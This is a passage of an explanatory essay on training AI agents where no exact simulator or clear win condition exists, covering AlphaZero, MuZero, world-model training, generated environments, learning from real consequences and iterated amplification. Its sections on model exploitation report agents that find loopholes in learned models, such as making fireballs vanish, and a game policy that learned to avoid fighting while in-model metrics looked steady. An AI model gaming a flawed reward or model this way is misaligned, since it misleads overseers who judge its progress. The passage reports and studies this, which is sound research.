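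Nobody seems to have published a training run of that size in which people choose the subquestions and the combined answers to them are the only target. To produce research plans, such a run would need people who can find useful subquestions about work they may not fully understand. It would also need a separate group of experts to judge the finished plans, because the overseers can't catch a mistake they share with the model.

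## Tasks without a simulator

A research plan is hard to judge partly because nobody can run the research a thousand times from the same starting point and see how it turns out. This difficulty is separate from the lack of a win condition. A task can have either problem, both or neither:

| | Clear result | No exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | Go: the rules show what follows from each move and who won | Style of a text: a program can rewrite a paragraph as often as it likes, but no rule scores the versions |
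| No exact simulator | Drug trial: patients recover or they don't, but no program can work out in advance which will | Economic policy: nobody can rerun a country's last decade, and people disagree about what counts as success |

The two gaps break different steps of the loop. Without an exact result, a search can still explore, but nothing outside the network corrects the values that guide it. Without a simulator, AlphaZero's kind of search can't explore, and results to train on arrive slowly. The copying step works in all four cases, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the decisions it copies.

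### What the rules of a game provide

AlphaZero's search can return to a position and try another move, so it learns what would have followed from moves it never plays in the actual game. Medical researchers can't observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug, so they have to compare groups. To tell apart two drugs that cure 51% and 50% of patients, they would need about 20,000 patients for each drug, by the same calculation as for the two Go moves in the opening section.

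The rules also let one network play both sides, so it always has an opponent of the right strength. Simulated games are fast enough that AlphaGo Zero's longer run used 29 million of them. At one experiment a day, that many trials would take about 79,000 years, or 79 years with a thousand laboratories working in parallel. If each of the 1,600 simulations in a single search were a day's experiment, choosing one move would take more than four years. Losing games during training also harms no one, whereas a program learning to prescribe drugs could harm patients with its mistakes.

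### MuZero: learning the model that the search uses

One response is to learn a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described how DeepMind's MuZero does this with three connected networks:

1. The first network turns recent board positions or screen images into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*.
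2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. It replaces the simulator inside the search.
3. The third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.
4. A Monte Carlo tree search runs on these imagined states. The program then makes its chosen move in the real game, which returns the actual next position and reward.
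5. For training, the program takes a stretch of real play, feeds the moves that were actually made through the second network for five steps, and compares each prediction with what happened.

The training loss adds up three errors over those steps:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \big( E_k^{\text{reward}} + E_k^{\text{value}} + E_k^{\text{policy}} \big) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each $E_k$ measures the error in a prediction MuZero makes $k$ moves ahead in its learned model. The predicted reward should match the actual reward, the predicted value should match the return $z$, and the predicted move probabilities should match the search's visit shares. In board games $z$ is the final result, and in Atari it combines several real rewards with the search's estimate of later rewards. The last term is AlphaGo Zero's penalty on large weights. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board,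 so it can omit any detail that doesn't help with these predictions.

During a search, MuZero uses the real game only to find the legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, though the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. Its learned model also continued to work well in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in training. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less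 accurate in Atari.

These results show that a program can search without being given the rules, though MuZero still learned from a great deal of experience. It played millions of board games against itself under the real rules. For each Atari game, it used about 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. A second version used 200 million frames, or 39 days of play, and had a median score of 731%. Even 39 days of continuous trial and error would still be difficult in a setting such as a hospital.

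### How optimisation exploits a flawed model

Over-optimisation affects learned models of the world as well as learned ratings. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, measured the effect in a video game where the player has to dodge fireballs. They recorded 10,000 attempts by a player that moved at random, trained a network to predict what happens next, and then trained an agent entirely inside that network's predictions. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They varied how much randomness the model added to its predictions:

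| Randomness of the model | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the agent was nearly perfect in the model but no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. The monsters in that version of the model never fired, so the agent hardly needed to exploit loopholes. In earlier trials, it had found some, such as moving in a way that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Extra randomness made such loopholes unreliable, and at a setting of 1.15 the agent did better in the real game than in the model. Finding that 1.15 was the best setting, however, required testing in the real game.

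*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. When the set of possible policies is large, almost any model whose rankings aren't equivalent to the real ones has such a pair. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the pair or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a program can plan without exploiting the model, under a relaxed definition of exploitation.

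Short horizons help because errors build up. If each predicted step has one chance in a thousand of going wrong, a 15-step prediction is free of errors 98.5% of the time, but a 1,400-step prediction only about 25% of the time. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little exploitation on a simulated balancing task, where predicted and actual rewards stayed close. It attributes this to the program looking only a short way ahead and making a new plan at every step.

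Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tested a long horizon in a game between two teams of five heroes. The policy learned only from imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. With this training alone, it won none of its real games. Changes to the rewards and the training episodes raised its win rate to 33.7%, but with further training its real wins fell from about 30 in 60 to between zero and eight within four to six updates, while progress inside the model appeared steady. The policy was learning to stop fighting because the model assigned too much reward to safe play. Kieto could not detect this from any of the quantities measured inside the model.

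Wins rose to 70.2% when the system both kept retraining the model on the policy's latest real games and penalised the policy for moving away from the version that had won the most real games so far. The old model had predicted the fall of defensive towers at about the right rate in its own training data, but at 1.79 times the real rate in games played by the new policy. The success was modest, since the policy won only from one side of the map, where the game's built-in player wins every time. The system also played about 46,000 real games, which would take 126 years at one a day, mostly to decide which versions to keep.

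### Learned worlds and simulated offices

Recorded experience can replace some of these trials. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned to predict recorded play, then to imitate it, and finally improved by trial and error inside its own predictions, with a penalty for straying far from the imitated policy. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer that learned without recordings and found diamonds within 100 million steps in the game itself. Dreamer 4's recordings replaced this practice, so its method suits tasks that somebody has already performed many times.

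More general models can now generate whole environments. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced in October, produces worlds that a user can explore and change in real time (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). One purpose of this work is to train agents, but the worlds can be inexact. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) notes Google's warning that objects and details can drift, and describes a castle tower that viewers saw change from square to round. The demonstrations don't establish that a robot trained in such a world would do as well outside it.

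Robot researchers therefore keep collecting data on real robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, which updates its model while a physical robot collects new experience with the latest policy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) names exploitation as the characteristic failure of training inside a model. It covers World4RL, which starts imagined attempts from key frames so that errors have less time to build up, and retrains the model alongside the policy.

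Office work looks easier, because much of it happens on computers, which a program can imitate exactly. In *WorkGenesis*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 practice tasks from public documents in 65 occupations. For each one, a language model wrote the missing files, a request and marking criteria. Another agent attempted the task, which exposed contradictions to repair. A 35-billion-parameter model then learned to imitate a stronger model's attempts. Its success rate on APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers, rose from 13.4% to 25.2%. The training was a single round of distillation from a fixed teacher.

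*MintAct* (2026) adds trial and error. Coding agents write imitation computer and phone environments, and the agent in training practises in them. The environments can be reset as often as needed, but a language model decides whether the agent has succeeded, and it has the weaknesses of any learned judge. The environments are also exact only for their own behaviour, not for the world outside them. A copy of a shop's website can show what happens on the site when an agent changes a price, but not whether customers will still buy.

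### Learning from real consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they think progress from human data alone is slowing, so AI systems should gather their own data by acting. The feedback would come from the environment instead of from "human prejudgement" (*Reading Notes of Welcome to the Era of Experience*). For example, someone who rates a plan for a bus lane before it opens can reward only what they already believe about bus lanes, but traffic counts taken afterwards can show that they were wrong.

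Collecting results from many users at once can make up for some of the slowness. An assistant with a million users, each of whom provides one result a day, would collect 29 million results in 29 days. That would work for advice on sleep or language learning, where results come quickly and a mistake does little harm. It wouldn't work for advice on running a national economy, because each country has only one economy to try it on.

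Sans, in *Entry #3*, accuses the essay of dismissing profound challenges. A more specific objection is that Silver's successes with learning from experience came, as Physics World points out, in the virtual worlds of computing and mathematics, where trials are easy to run and exact. They are therefore weak evidence about settings where trials are difficult and inexact. Real consequences supply part of the missing win condition because they give a result that no human had to judge, although someone still has to choose what to measure and an agent may exploit a poor choice. They do not replace the missing simulator. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported first investment of around one billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

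### Searching over questions

Iterated amplification searches over questions and answers instead of states of the world, so it can retry and backtrack without a simulator. A person can ask a fresh copy of the model the same question, break the question down differently, or abandon a line of thought that leads nowhere, using only some computation. This gives iterated amplification much of what AlphaZero gets from the rules of the game.

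Amplification is limited by whether the necessary facts can be derived by reasoning from information the model already has. In Christiano's example of salt and sugar, the model already had both solubilities. If it had had only one, no choice of subquestions would have produced the other, unless the copies could derive it from other information they had. A mathematical proof needs no new measurements, so reasoning alone can achieve a lot. For a new drug, known chemistry rules out some side effects, but only testing in patients can settle the rest.

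The amplified system could ask for an experiment and use the result as the answer to a subquestion. It would wait as long for the result as any other method, though good questions might let it learn more from each trial. A competitor trained by trial and error would be just as short of trials, so amplification is at a disadvantage in only one respect. Trial and error can store lessons in a network's weights even if no one can state them, while the person directing amplification can use only what appears in answers.

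Suppose a person asks copies of the model how traffic would respond to each of twenty plans and chooses the plan with the best forecast. The copies then serve as a learned model of traffic in place of a simulator, and the choice favours plans whose benefits they overestimate. Choosing among twenty plans gives far fewer chances to select an error than searching through millions of imagined games, so the damage should be smaller. But if the copies share a mistaken belief about drivers, asking more of them would only confirm the forecast. Finding the mistake would require traffic counts from a real street.
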